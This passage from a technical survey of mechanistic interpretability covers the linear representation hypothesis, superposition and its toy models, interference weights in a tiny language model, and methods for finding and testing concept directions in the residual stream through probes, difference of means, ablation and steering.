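The objection does not apply to the algebra or the parallel offsets. Parallel offsets would not arise by chance, so they need an explanation. The test for them can also fail, as it did when Park and colleagues did not find a shared direction for the relation between a thing and its part. But the orthogonality of separable concepts is weak evidence until someone shows that inseparable concepts behave differently under the same inner product.

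The theory also covers only concepts with counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen". Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that concept has no natural opposite. The proofs also rely on the softmax formula, which applies only at the last layer.

### Decodable or used

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-posed question. They propose that researchers specify the model, the location within it, the feature, and the distribution of texts in every claim. Each can change the answer. In a network trained on the game of Othello, for example, a linear probe reads "my disc or yours" far better than "black or white". The same name can also refer to different features in different studies. Park and colleagues' "gender" concerns noun pairs such as "king" and "queen", while the gender feature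 in Claude 3 Sonnet concerns bias in sentences about a nurse, for example.

They also separate two claims that papers often merge. One is that the model forms a linear representation of the feature, so that a linear map can decode it. Writing $h_l(x)$ for the vector at location $l$ and $y_f(x)$ for the true value of the feature, the condition is that some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell_f\big(W h_l(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

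where $\ell_f$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is the error we are willing to tolerate. The other claim is that the model uses the representation. To test it, an experimenter changes the feature in the stream and checks whether the output changes in the way that a real change of the feature would imply.

Suppose a model writes "this text is French" along a direction $d$, and every later component reads only directions orthogonal to $d$. A probe would detect French perfectly, even though the model never uses this information and deleting $d$ would not change its output. A probe can also succeed by reading something that correlates with the feature, such as accented letters.

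A successful intervention is stronger evidence of use, but the outcome depends on what the experimenter added. Oskin's installed channels, described earlier, showed that signals along random directions can reach the output even though the model had never sent signals along them. So it makes sense that Lee and colleagues require a feature to be decodable before they ask whether the model uses it.

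The formula doesn't specify how much error to tolerate. If 90 percent of the texts in $D$ are English, we can set $W = 0$, always guess "English", and be right 90 percent of the time. With a tolerance of 10 percent, every model would linearly represent "this text is English", including one with random weights. The tolerance has to be well below the error of the best constant guess for the claim to be informative about the model.

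Some researchers instead test whether a linear probe does better than chance, so they don't have to choose a tolerance. Lee and colleagues object that such a test can only reject a particular assumption about what an unstructured stream would look like. For example, if a probe does better on the true labels than on randomly shuffled ones, the vectors are related to the feature, but a mostly nonlinear representation could pass the same test.

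Most papers in the survey cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes or sparse autoencoders without testing it, often based on results about another layer or feature. If the hypothesis is false in their setting, their measurements remain valid, but the linear tools may have missed structure that a nonlinear method would have found.

### When two descriptions are the same

The word "direction" is also mathematically ambiguous. Researchers store both a steering vector and the weights of a linear probe as a list with one number per stream dimension, and often compare them by cosine similarity. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of object. If we describe the stream in new coordinates, $h' = Ah$, then a vector $v$ that we add to the stream becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$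 to give the same readings as before.

Let $v$ and $w$ both be (1, 1), and let $A$ multiply the first coordinate by 10.

| | Vector to add | Probe | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old coordinates | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| New coordinates | (10, 1) | (0.1, 1) | 2 | 0.20 |

Adding the vector raises the probe's reading by 2 in both descriptions, but the cosine between the probe and the vector drops from 1 to 0.20, even though the model's behaviour is unchanged. So, unlike the increase in the reading, whether the probe and the steering vector point the same way depends on the choice of coordinates, or at least of an inner product.

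The "group action" in the title is a precise statement of which changes of coordinates count as a mere change of description. Different measurements survive different changes:

| Measurement | Changes that leave it intact |
|---|---|
| Whether two offsets are parallel, the dimension of a subspace | Any invertible linear map, and shifts |
| Cosine between two offsets, participation ratio | Rotations, uniform rescaling, and shifts |
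| Distance between two activations, size of a steering vector | Rotations and shifts |

The architecture limits a researcher's choice in some cases. The attention scores stay the same if we replace $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$, for any invertible $\Lambda$. The cosine between two keys can change, so it depends on how the weights are written and not only on what the model computes. Yao and colleagues mention a method that saves memory by discarding cached keys according to their cosines. This method could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

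The replacement does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there. Rotating the stream, as in the previous section, rotates probes and steering vectors together and preserves the angle between them. The warning therefore matters most for queries and keys, and for studies that fit a vector in one way and use it in another. For example, one well-known experiment on refusal added a vector to the stream at its original length, and also removed the stream's component along that vector, which uses only the vector's direction. Yao and colleagues consider both operations legitimate, but the two operations test different claims.

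A critic could answer that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are real facts about the model. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that such a fact describes one training run until someone shows that it recurs in others. They also think their framework makes the dispute over the causal inner product more precise, by treating it as a question of which inner product the evidence supports.

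### Why training might produce directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues expect linear features because linear maps make up the vast majority of a network's arithmetic. Reading a linear feature takes one dot product, whereas computing the sign-agreement property from the first section takes two MLP neurons. If several later components need that property, an MLP layer can compute it once and write the result along a direction, and each component can then read it with one dot product.

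This is a plausible reason to expect directions for features that many components use. It gives no reason to expect them for information that the model keeps but hardly uses, or that only a few neurons need. It also doesn't explain why a feature would use one dimension rather than two, since reading a plane takes only two dot products. The argument is about what would be efficient, and doesn't show that training finds it. Lee and colleagues call the idea largely speculative.

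A second reason comes from the training objective. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training data. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical analysis in which this loss and the softmax promote linear structure. A short calculation shows how that can happen. Let $v_1$ be the unembedding offset from "king" to "queen" and $v_2$ the offset from "man" to "woman". Suppose that whenever a change of context makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", it makes "woman" more likely relative to "man" by the same factor. A model that matches the data must then satisfy

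$$\lambda(x)^\top v_1 = \lambda(x)^\top v_2 + c$$

for every text $x$, with the same constant $c$. Subtracting the equation for another text $x'$ gives

$$\big(\lambda(x)-\lambda(x')\big)^\top (v_1 - v_2) = 0.$$

If the differences between contexts span the whole space, the only solution is that the two offsets are equal, $v_1 = v_2$. In this case, the parallel structure follows from a regularity in the language and the form of the softmax.

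Real text satisfies the premise only roughly. After "She picked up the bishop and then the", "queen" becomes likely because of chess, but "woman" does not. We should therefore expect the offsets to be approximate, and more accurate for some pairs than for others, much as the analogy tests found. The calculation also doesn't explain anything about concepts that don't correspond to a contrast between possible next words.

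If linear structure comes from the probabilities in this way, it should not depend on the details of a particular network. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that give the same probabilities or in none. This is consistent with the freedom to choose $A$ described above, since an invertible linear map keeps parallel offsets parallel even when it changes the angles between concepts.

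### Facts that models learn without a linear map

A third explanation starts from cases where linearity fails. Hernandez and others looked for a matrix and an offset that turn a model's vector for a subject into its vector for a related object:

$$h_{\text{object}} = W h_{\text{subject}} + b.$$

Lee and colleagues reported that a single linear map worked well for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their CEOs, although the models had learned both kinds of fact. Jack Merullo and others followed this up in 2025 with GPT-J and OLMo-7B. They found that such maps tend to exist for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, and to be missing when the two rarely do.

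This is hard to explain by efficiency alone, because an efficient format should be just as useful for CEOs as for capitals. The softmax argument explains it better if we add that a model matches the data less precisely for rare pairs, though this link is only a guess. The evidence so far is a correlation. Capitals also differ from CEOs in other ways, such as seldom changing, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequency is the cause.

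These maps are also more general than directions. The king–queen offset is the special case in which $W$ is the identity matrix, so the map only adds $b$. A full matrix can rotate, stretch and discard parts of the subject's vector, so a good fit does not show that "capital of" is one direction in the stream. But if no map of this kind fits a relation, a constant offset won't fit it either.

### Proofs for the last layer, evidence from the middle

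The theory and the experiments concern different parts of the network. The results of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues assume that the vector goes straight into the unembedding. Most experiments find the clearest linear structure well before that point. Lee and colleagues list several:

| Feature | Where linear methods work best |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, toxicity | Middle layers, with a decline towards the end |
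| Political perspective | Middle layers |
| Refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three similar traits | Layer 15 of 28 |
| Places and dates | No further improvement after about halfway |

Researchers have most often found nonlinear arrangements, such as spirals for numbers, at the last layer, which is where the theorems apply.

The theorems do not cover every feature, so neither finding contradicts them. The softmax constrains the final sum in the stream but not the partial sum at layer 15, which later layers can still transform nonlinearly. A study that uses linear probes in the middle of a network therefore cannot rely on these proofs and needs separate evidence.

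Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different features. The theorems concern contrasts between possible next words, while sentiment and political perspective help a model choose the next word but are not themselves such contrasts. Once the model has chosen, keeping that information easy to read is less useful. This account fits older results on image classifiers, whose task is to name what is in the picture. Garg and colleagues cite experiments in which linear probes detected cats and dogs increasingly well in deeper layers.

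Lee and colleagues still list the question as open. A direct test would track one next-word contrast, such as English against French, and one background property, such as sentiment, through every layer of the same model on the same texts. If the account is right, the next-word contrast should be clearest at the end of the model and the background property in the middle.

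## How can the stream carry more features than it has dimensions?

A 768-dimensional stream can have only 768 mutually orthogonal directions, but language models seem to need many more features than that. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Its unembedding therefore has about 31 directions for every dimension.

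The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This causes interference: when one feature is active, reading another feature's direction gives a small false signal.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues credit the idea to research on word embeddings by Arora and others. That research suggested that the embedding of a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors, one for each meaning. The embedding of "bank" would then combine a vector for rivers with a vector for money.

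### Nearly orthogonal directions are plentiful

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.036 for $d = 768$. Ten thousand random directions form about 50 million pairs, and we should expect only about one pair to have an absolute cosine above 0.2.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) measures the degree of superposition by finding each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and averaging the results. A value of zero means all the features are orthogonal. For our 10,000 random directions, the value would be about 0.14.

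The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the width of the stream. If the absolute cosine between every pair of directions must stay below a limit $\mu$, a standard argument guarantees room for about $e^{d\mu^2/4}$ directions in $d$ dimensions. For $\mu = 0.2$, this gives about 2,200 directions in 768 dimensions and 4.7 million in 1,536, so doubling the width squares the number. The guarantee is conservative, since 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions come close to meeting the limit.

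### Why few features can be active at once

Suppose a 768-dimensional stream stores 10,000 features along random directions, and each active feature has the value 1. Reading an inactive feature gives the sum of the cosines between its direction and those of the active features, rather than the correct value of zero. These cosines have random signs and partly cancel, so with $k$ active features the sum has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/768}$.

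| Active features | Typical interference | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 820 |
| 768 | 1.00 | 2,800 |

With ten active features, a later component that counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5 would make about one mistake every 17 tokens, across all 10,000 features. With a hundred active, it would detect hundreds of absent features on each token. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most tokens. Many features of language are very sparse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that language models have learned about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

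Sparsity limits interference on ordinary text, but it doesn't protect a model from unusual inputs. An attacker can search for inputs that activate combinations of features never found in natural data, so that their interference adds up. In the toy model described next, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues wanted to show that training can produce superposition. They generated artificial data in which they knew the features, because in a real model nobody has a complete list. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the $n$ values into a vector $h$ with only $m$ entries and then tries to recover them:

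$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU is the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, applied to each entry. The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the model uses the same direction for writing and for reading. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, what the model stores depends on the sparsity.

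| How often each feature is zero | What the model stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, in two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five features, in a pentagon |

At every level of sparsity, a version of the model trained without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions, and these were the most important ones.

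Suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, with the value 1, and all features are equally important. If we leave out the bias, the linear model's total squared error over the $n$ possible inputs is $\lVert I - W^\top W\rVert^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since $W^\top W$ passes through $m$ dimensions, its rank is at most $m$, so the error can't be less than $n-m$. For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 3. The model can reach this minimum by storing two features perfectly and dropping three, so spreading the features out can't improve on it. If some features matter more than others, dropping the least important ones is strictly better than spreading them out.

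Five unit vectors arranged in a pentagon would give the linear model an error of 7.5. Most of that error comes from negative readings for absent features. The ReLU sets these readings to zero, which reduces the error to 0.95, well below 3.

### The pentagon, worked through

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.309. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.809. When only feature 1 is active, the five readings are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero but leaves false readings of 0.309 for the two neighbouring features.

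A bias of −0.309 reduces these to zero as well. It also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.691, but the total error still falls from 0.95 to 0.48. The table shows the outputs with this bias.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows how superposition fails. Features 1 and 3 are both present, but they point in largely opposite directions, and their sum points exactly along feature 2. The model therefore misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent.

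Roe and Goldstein calculate in *Alternative Models of Superposition* that if each of the pentagon's five features is active 5 percent of the time, exactly one is active on about 20 percent of inputs and two or more are active on about 2 percent. The pentagon therefore rarely fails. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active on 81 percent of inputs.

Longer vectors can compensate for the weakened signal. With vectors of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature with the value 1 gives an output of 1, and its neighbours still give 0. But the bias subtracts the same amount from weak signals as from strong ones, so a feature with the value 0.5 gives only 0.28, and any value below 0.31 gives 0. Trained models end up with a smaller bias, which lets some false signal through.

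We can also calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i = 1$, a feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and a feature in the pentagon has 2/5. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a model on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the values of $D_i$ clustered at fractions like these. They suspect this regular geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

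In these experiments the features were independent. When some features instead tended to occur together, the model tended to make them orthogonal. If there wasn't enough room, it placed them side by side, and with even less room it merged them into one direction. It tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference.

### How many features fit

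*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg and colleagues, studies how many dimensions a layer needs to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at once. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, and the reader has to recover all of them to within an error $\varepsilon$, for every combination of $k$ features. The number needed depends on how the reader works. The table leaves out constant factors and the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

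| Reading method | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions that any design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with one dot product per feature | $k^2 \log m$ | $\dfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log\dfrac{m}{k}$ |
| Non-linear | $k \log\dfrac{m}{k}$ | Not part of their comparison |

The linear bounds are new, while the non-linear one is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions as long as $k$ stays fixed.

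For linear reading, keeping every cosine below $\varepsilon/k$ is enough, because the total interference from $k$ active features is then below $\varepsilon$. Random directions satisfy this condition once $d$ is around $(\log m)/(\varepsilon/k)^2 = k^2(\log m)/\varepsilon^2$, which gives the factor of $k^2$.

A cleverer arrangement can't do much better. An $m$-by-$m$ matrix can list how strongly each probe responds to each feature. All the signals pass through $d$ dimensions, so the matrix's rank is at most $d$, and a low-rank matrix can't be close to the identity. If $d$ is too small, some probe responds by more than $\varepsilon/k$ to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these responses have the same sign, so a text with exactly $k$ features from that same-sign group would cause a false signal larger than $\varepsilon$.

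A non-linear method can read the features from fewer dimensions because it estimates them all together. The classical method finds the set of feature values that reproduces the whole vector with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the pentagon, suppose the stream is 0.2 times the direction of feature 1. The method gives feature 1 the value 0.2 and its neighbours zero, whereas a dot product with feature 2's direction gives 0.06 because it doesn't correct for feature 1. With only two dimensions, though, even the non-linear method can't always recover two active features. When features 1 and 3 are active together, it fails because feature 2 alone reproduces the same vector with a smaller sum.

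The gap widens quickly as $k$ grows. With a million features and ten active at once, the formulas give about 1,400 dimensions for linear reading and 115 for non-linear reading, ignoring constants. With twenty active, they give about 5,500 and 216.

These bounds hold for every combination of features, including the worst. For ten active features out of a million and an error below 0.5, the proof's construction uses about 22,000 dimensions. In typical combinations the cosines partly cancel, so by the calculation in the earlier table, about 1,200 dimensions would keep false readings to around one in 50 tokens. Training on ordinary text puts little pressure on a model to handle the worst case.

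Adding a bias and a ReLU to each dot product doesn't improve the linear bound for detecting whether a feature is present. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if it can separate texts with the feature from texts without it, a threshold on the dot product can do the same. The ReLU is crucial in the toy model because that model's loss penalizes every small false signal, while Garg and colleagues accept any error below $\varepsilon$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) includes the accepted error in its definition of superposition, which requires that the features' directions overlap and that one decoder of a specified type can still read each feature to a specified accuracy.

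The exponential growth also depends on $k$ staying fixed as the number of features increases, so each feature has to become rarer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues derive a limit for features that instead keep the same probability $p$ of being active, which is $1/(p\log(1/p))$ features per dimension, up to a constant. Ignoring that constant, the limit is about 145 features per dimension if each is active on one token in a thousand, and about 72,000 if each is active on one in a million.

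Storing features is also easier than computing with them. The 3,072 neurons in one of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers can read at most 3,072 directions, however many the stream contains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of true-or-false tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

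However, some computation in superposition is possible. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a model with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, an exact solution takes two neurons per feature, and 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the model shared neurons among them and approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

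### Interference between weights

Superposition also affects the virtual weights between components. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reinterpret the toy model as a circuit that should copy each feature to its own output. With 100 features, the ideal circuit has 100 weights of 1 and 9,900 weights of 0. With only 20 dimensions between input and output, the model can't set all of these weights separately, so many that should be 0 are not. Olah et al. call these interference weights.

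When Olah and colleagues trained two such models from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were also larger in this simple circuit, so one could discard the small ones. In a second toy model with a more complicated circuit, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues call the note preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

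Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same effect in a language model trained on ordinary text and code. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using units that are easier to interpret, and kept the transcoder's remaining error as a separate correction. Multiplying out every connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits gave about 331 million virtual weights, which are exact because the model has no normalization layers.

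One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

The model tolerates this weight because it hardly ever matters. Other paths lower the logit of "utions" so much that its probability stays negligible. To measure how much a weight matters, Turner, Wu and Batson define its effectiveness as an estimate of how far removing it would change the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, this is

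$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p_j$ is the probability of the token, and the average runs over the training text. Suppose two sources are active equally often, with $s = 1$. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.000008 each time, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 10 percent contributes 0.045, over 5,000 times as much.

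A large virtual weight need not reflect anything useful that the model has learned. Training adjusts the vectors that components write and read, and each vector affects thousands of virtual weights, so a change that improves some of them also alters others. If these side effects rarely affect the output, training does little to correct them.

Effectiveness measures the size of a weight's effect but not whether the effect is good. Helpfulness, defined as the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, measures that. Large weights are sometimes helpful. For example, one feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to parts of Chinese characters, as we'd expect. But another feature, for the ends of words in French and other European languages, has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and these are useless or harmful. In a sample of all types of connection, the most effective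 weights were helpful, but only some of those with medium effectiveness were.

They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at the same percentages.

The remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, which is too many for anyone to read like a program. Keeping only 1 percent made the model perform much worse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had a positive average helpfulness, although a small fraction of the weights accounted for most of the total benefit. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same computation might need fewer connections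 between better-chosen units.

The result also bears on Wang's map of connections, because composition scores can't separate connections that training favoured from side effects that it tolerated.

### Do the directions have to be nearly orthogonal?

Garg and colleagues prove that two features can have almost parallel directions and still be easy to read if the model reads each feature along a different direction from the one it writes along. Suppose the model writes two features along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. It can read the first with the probe (1, −1.33) and the second with (0, 1.67). Each probe gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. Each probe must respond only weakly to the other features' written vectors, but the cosines between those vectors can be large.

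This also works when there are far more features than dimensions. Starting from nearly orthogonal vectors, we can add the same large vector to everything the model writes. We then add a second large vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe. The written vectors now all point in almost the same direction, but the readings hardly change. This requires longer vectors, because if the written vectors and the probes all have lengths close to 1, the features have to be nearly orthogonal. High cosines between feature directions are therefore weak evidence of interference, unless we also know how later components read them.

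Roe and Goldstein make a more radical challenge, concluding that neither near-orthogonality nor an element-wise non-linearity is always necessary for superposition. They placed 100 features in two dimensions without a ReLU. Each training example had one target feature, plus weak random values for some of the others, and the loss counted only the error on the target. The trained model gave the highest output to the correct feature for 31 of the 100. They spent about 30 hours on the experiments and say they aren't confident in the findings.

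Commenters on the post objected that this loss makes the task too easy. If 100 directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so activating one feature produces almost the same reading for the next. The loss doesn't count these false signals, but they matter to a later layer whose computation depends on which features are absent. Roe and Goldstein acknowledge that picking out the target in the loss acts as a hidden non-linearity, but reply that real models may have effective ways of handling a lot of interference.

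The objection seems right for the middle of a network. At the unembedding, the task is a little closer to theirs, because the token with the highest logit is the top prediction even if other logits are also high. But the usual training loss still penalizes high logits for wrong tokens, since the softmax divides by a sum over all tokens.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether models tend toward near-orthogonality. It argues that they align related features to share information between them. If a text about a dog also gives a positive reading for "animal", that reading is correct, so the overlap is useful.

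### From toy models to large ones

Several groups, including researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced results from the original toy model. This makes the toy results reliable, but it doesn't show that large models work the same way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues expect superposition to occur in large models too, but they are much less certain about the geometric patterns. Real features differ in importance and sparsity and often occur together, and each of these properties distorted the regular shapes even in the toy model.

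Which features a model drops may depend on its width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that in narrow models, some features have vectors of almost zero length, although all the features are equally important. In wide models, every feature has a substantial vector, even when there are more features than dimensions.

The tiny language model is better evidence than the toy models because it learned from real text. Its "utions" example also involves only tokens and logits, so it doesn't depend on how anyone identified the features. The evidence for large models is less direct. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together over millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights but had not tested how they affected the loss. Measuring helpfulness for every connection took too much computation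 even in the one-layer model, and in a large model researchers first have to find the features that the weights connect.

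## How is the direction of a chosen concept found, and does the model use it?

Researchers often start with a concept they can name, such as truth or sentiment, and collect texts that differ in it. They estimate a direction from the residual stream vectors for those texts, then test whether later layers use that direction.

### Three ways to get a direction

The simplest method contrasts two sets of inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To find a direction for short-sightedness, Braun gave Llama 2-7B-Chat each question twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one. Braun recorded the stream at the answer letter in layer 13. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the two vectors for question $i$, the direction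 is their average difference:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

This equals the difference between the two class means. The subtraction removes what the two copies share but keeps everything that differs systematically, so if the short-sighted answer were always B, the direction would partly represent the letter B. The estimate needs little data. For most of Braun's 36 datasets, each about a different behaviour, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs.

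Some concepts have no natural opposite, so researchers subtract a general baseline instead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did this for 500 words in Gemma3-27B. For each word, it took the residual stream at the end of "Tell me about" plus the word and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. The cosines between the resulting vectors averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Cosines between random directions in 5,376 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.014, which means many of the vectors overlap far more than random ones would.

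The second method, a linear probe, learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$ predicts the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression. The probe's direction is $w$ scaled to length one.

Distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), instead looks for a direction that has the right effect on the output. Take the earlier sentence "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the answer is the second name. The search for a direction that encodes "first name or second name" goes as follows:

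1. Run the model on this sentence and on another whose answer is the first name, and record the stream vectors $h$ and $h'$.
2. Run the first sentence again, but replace its value along a candidate direction $v$ with the value from the other sentence: $h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$.
3. Compare the output with what it should be if only the position had changed, here "John".
4. Adjust $v$ to bring the two closer, over many pairs of sentences, and leave the model's weights alone.

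*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the method finds a subspace of several dimensions by learning an orthogonal matrix. The method uses this matrix to rotate both vectors, swaps a few coordinates and rotates back. Researchers then test the swap on new pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that give the predicted output.

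### When two methods disagree

Suppose a two-dimensional stream has a mean of (0, 0) on texts without a concept and (2, 0) on texts with it. Within each class, the vectors scatter around the mean with the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The difference of means points along (1, 0). If both classes are Gaussian, the best linear classifier points along

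$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-) = \frac{4}{3}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0\end{bmatrix} \propto \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ -1\end{bmatrix},$$

a formula known as linear discriminant analysis. The two directions are 27 degrees apart.

| Direction read | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | Ratio | Texts misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 15.9% |
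| (2, −1) | 4 | 1.73 | 2.31 | 12.4% |

The second coordinate has the same average with and without the concept, but it still helps tell the two cases apart. Noise tends to move both coordinates in the same direction, so subtracting half of the second from the first removes some of the noise.

Steering should turn the average text without the concept into the average text with it, which means adding (2, 0). If we instead steer along the classifier's direction by adding (1.6, −0.8), the classifier's reading rises by 4, the full gap between the classes. But this also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept. If that coordinate stands for formality, the text becomes less formal.

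So the classifier's direction is suited to detecting a concept and the difference of means to steering the model. The causal inner product, covered earlier, likewise used an inverse covariance matrix to relate the direction for reading a concept to the direction for changing it.

The classifier keeps its advantage only if new texts have the same correlations. If the covariance between the coordinates changed from 0.5 to −0.5, the classifier would misclassify 22.5 percent of texts, while reading along (1, 0) would still misclassify 15.9 percent. Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) therefore correct for the covariance only when they test on the dataset the training examples came from. They also prove that, with unlimited data and equal covariances, logistic regression finds the same direction as the formula above.

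### Testing whether the model uses it

A model can carry a decodable feature without using it, so experimenters also change the stream along the direction $v$ and run the rest of the model.

| Test | New stream vector | What a change in the output adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $h - (v\cdot h)\,v$ | The model depends on something along $v$ for these texts |
| Swapping | $h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$ | The output follows the value along $v$, at sizes that occur on real texts |
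| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | Later layers respond to $v$, though perhaps only at sizes that never occur |

Each test needs controls, because a large enough push in any direction will change the output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream vector's length, so that results are comparable between models. A direction is shown to represent "Paris", for example, only if adding it raises the probability of Paris relative to a control concept, adding the control concept's direction lowers that relative probability, and adding random directions does neither.

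*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) used a control of this kind on a model that processes images and text. Adding a probe's main direction moved an internal readout of an object's position the predicted way 90 percent of the time. Adding an equally long vector that the probe could not detect moved the readout the predicted way only about as often as chance.

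*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence that models use such directions. Its models tracked a state through a series of moves. The experimenters replaced the true state with a false one by editing a low-dimensional part of the stream at one token. The models then applied the next move to the false state and predicted the result. A vector that only promoted one answer could not have this effect, because the right answer depends on a move the model has not yet applied. Editing one dimension was enough in one task, and editing two was enough in another.

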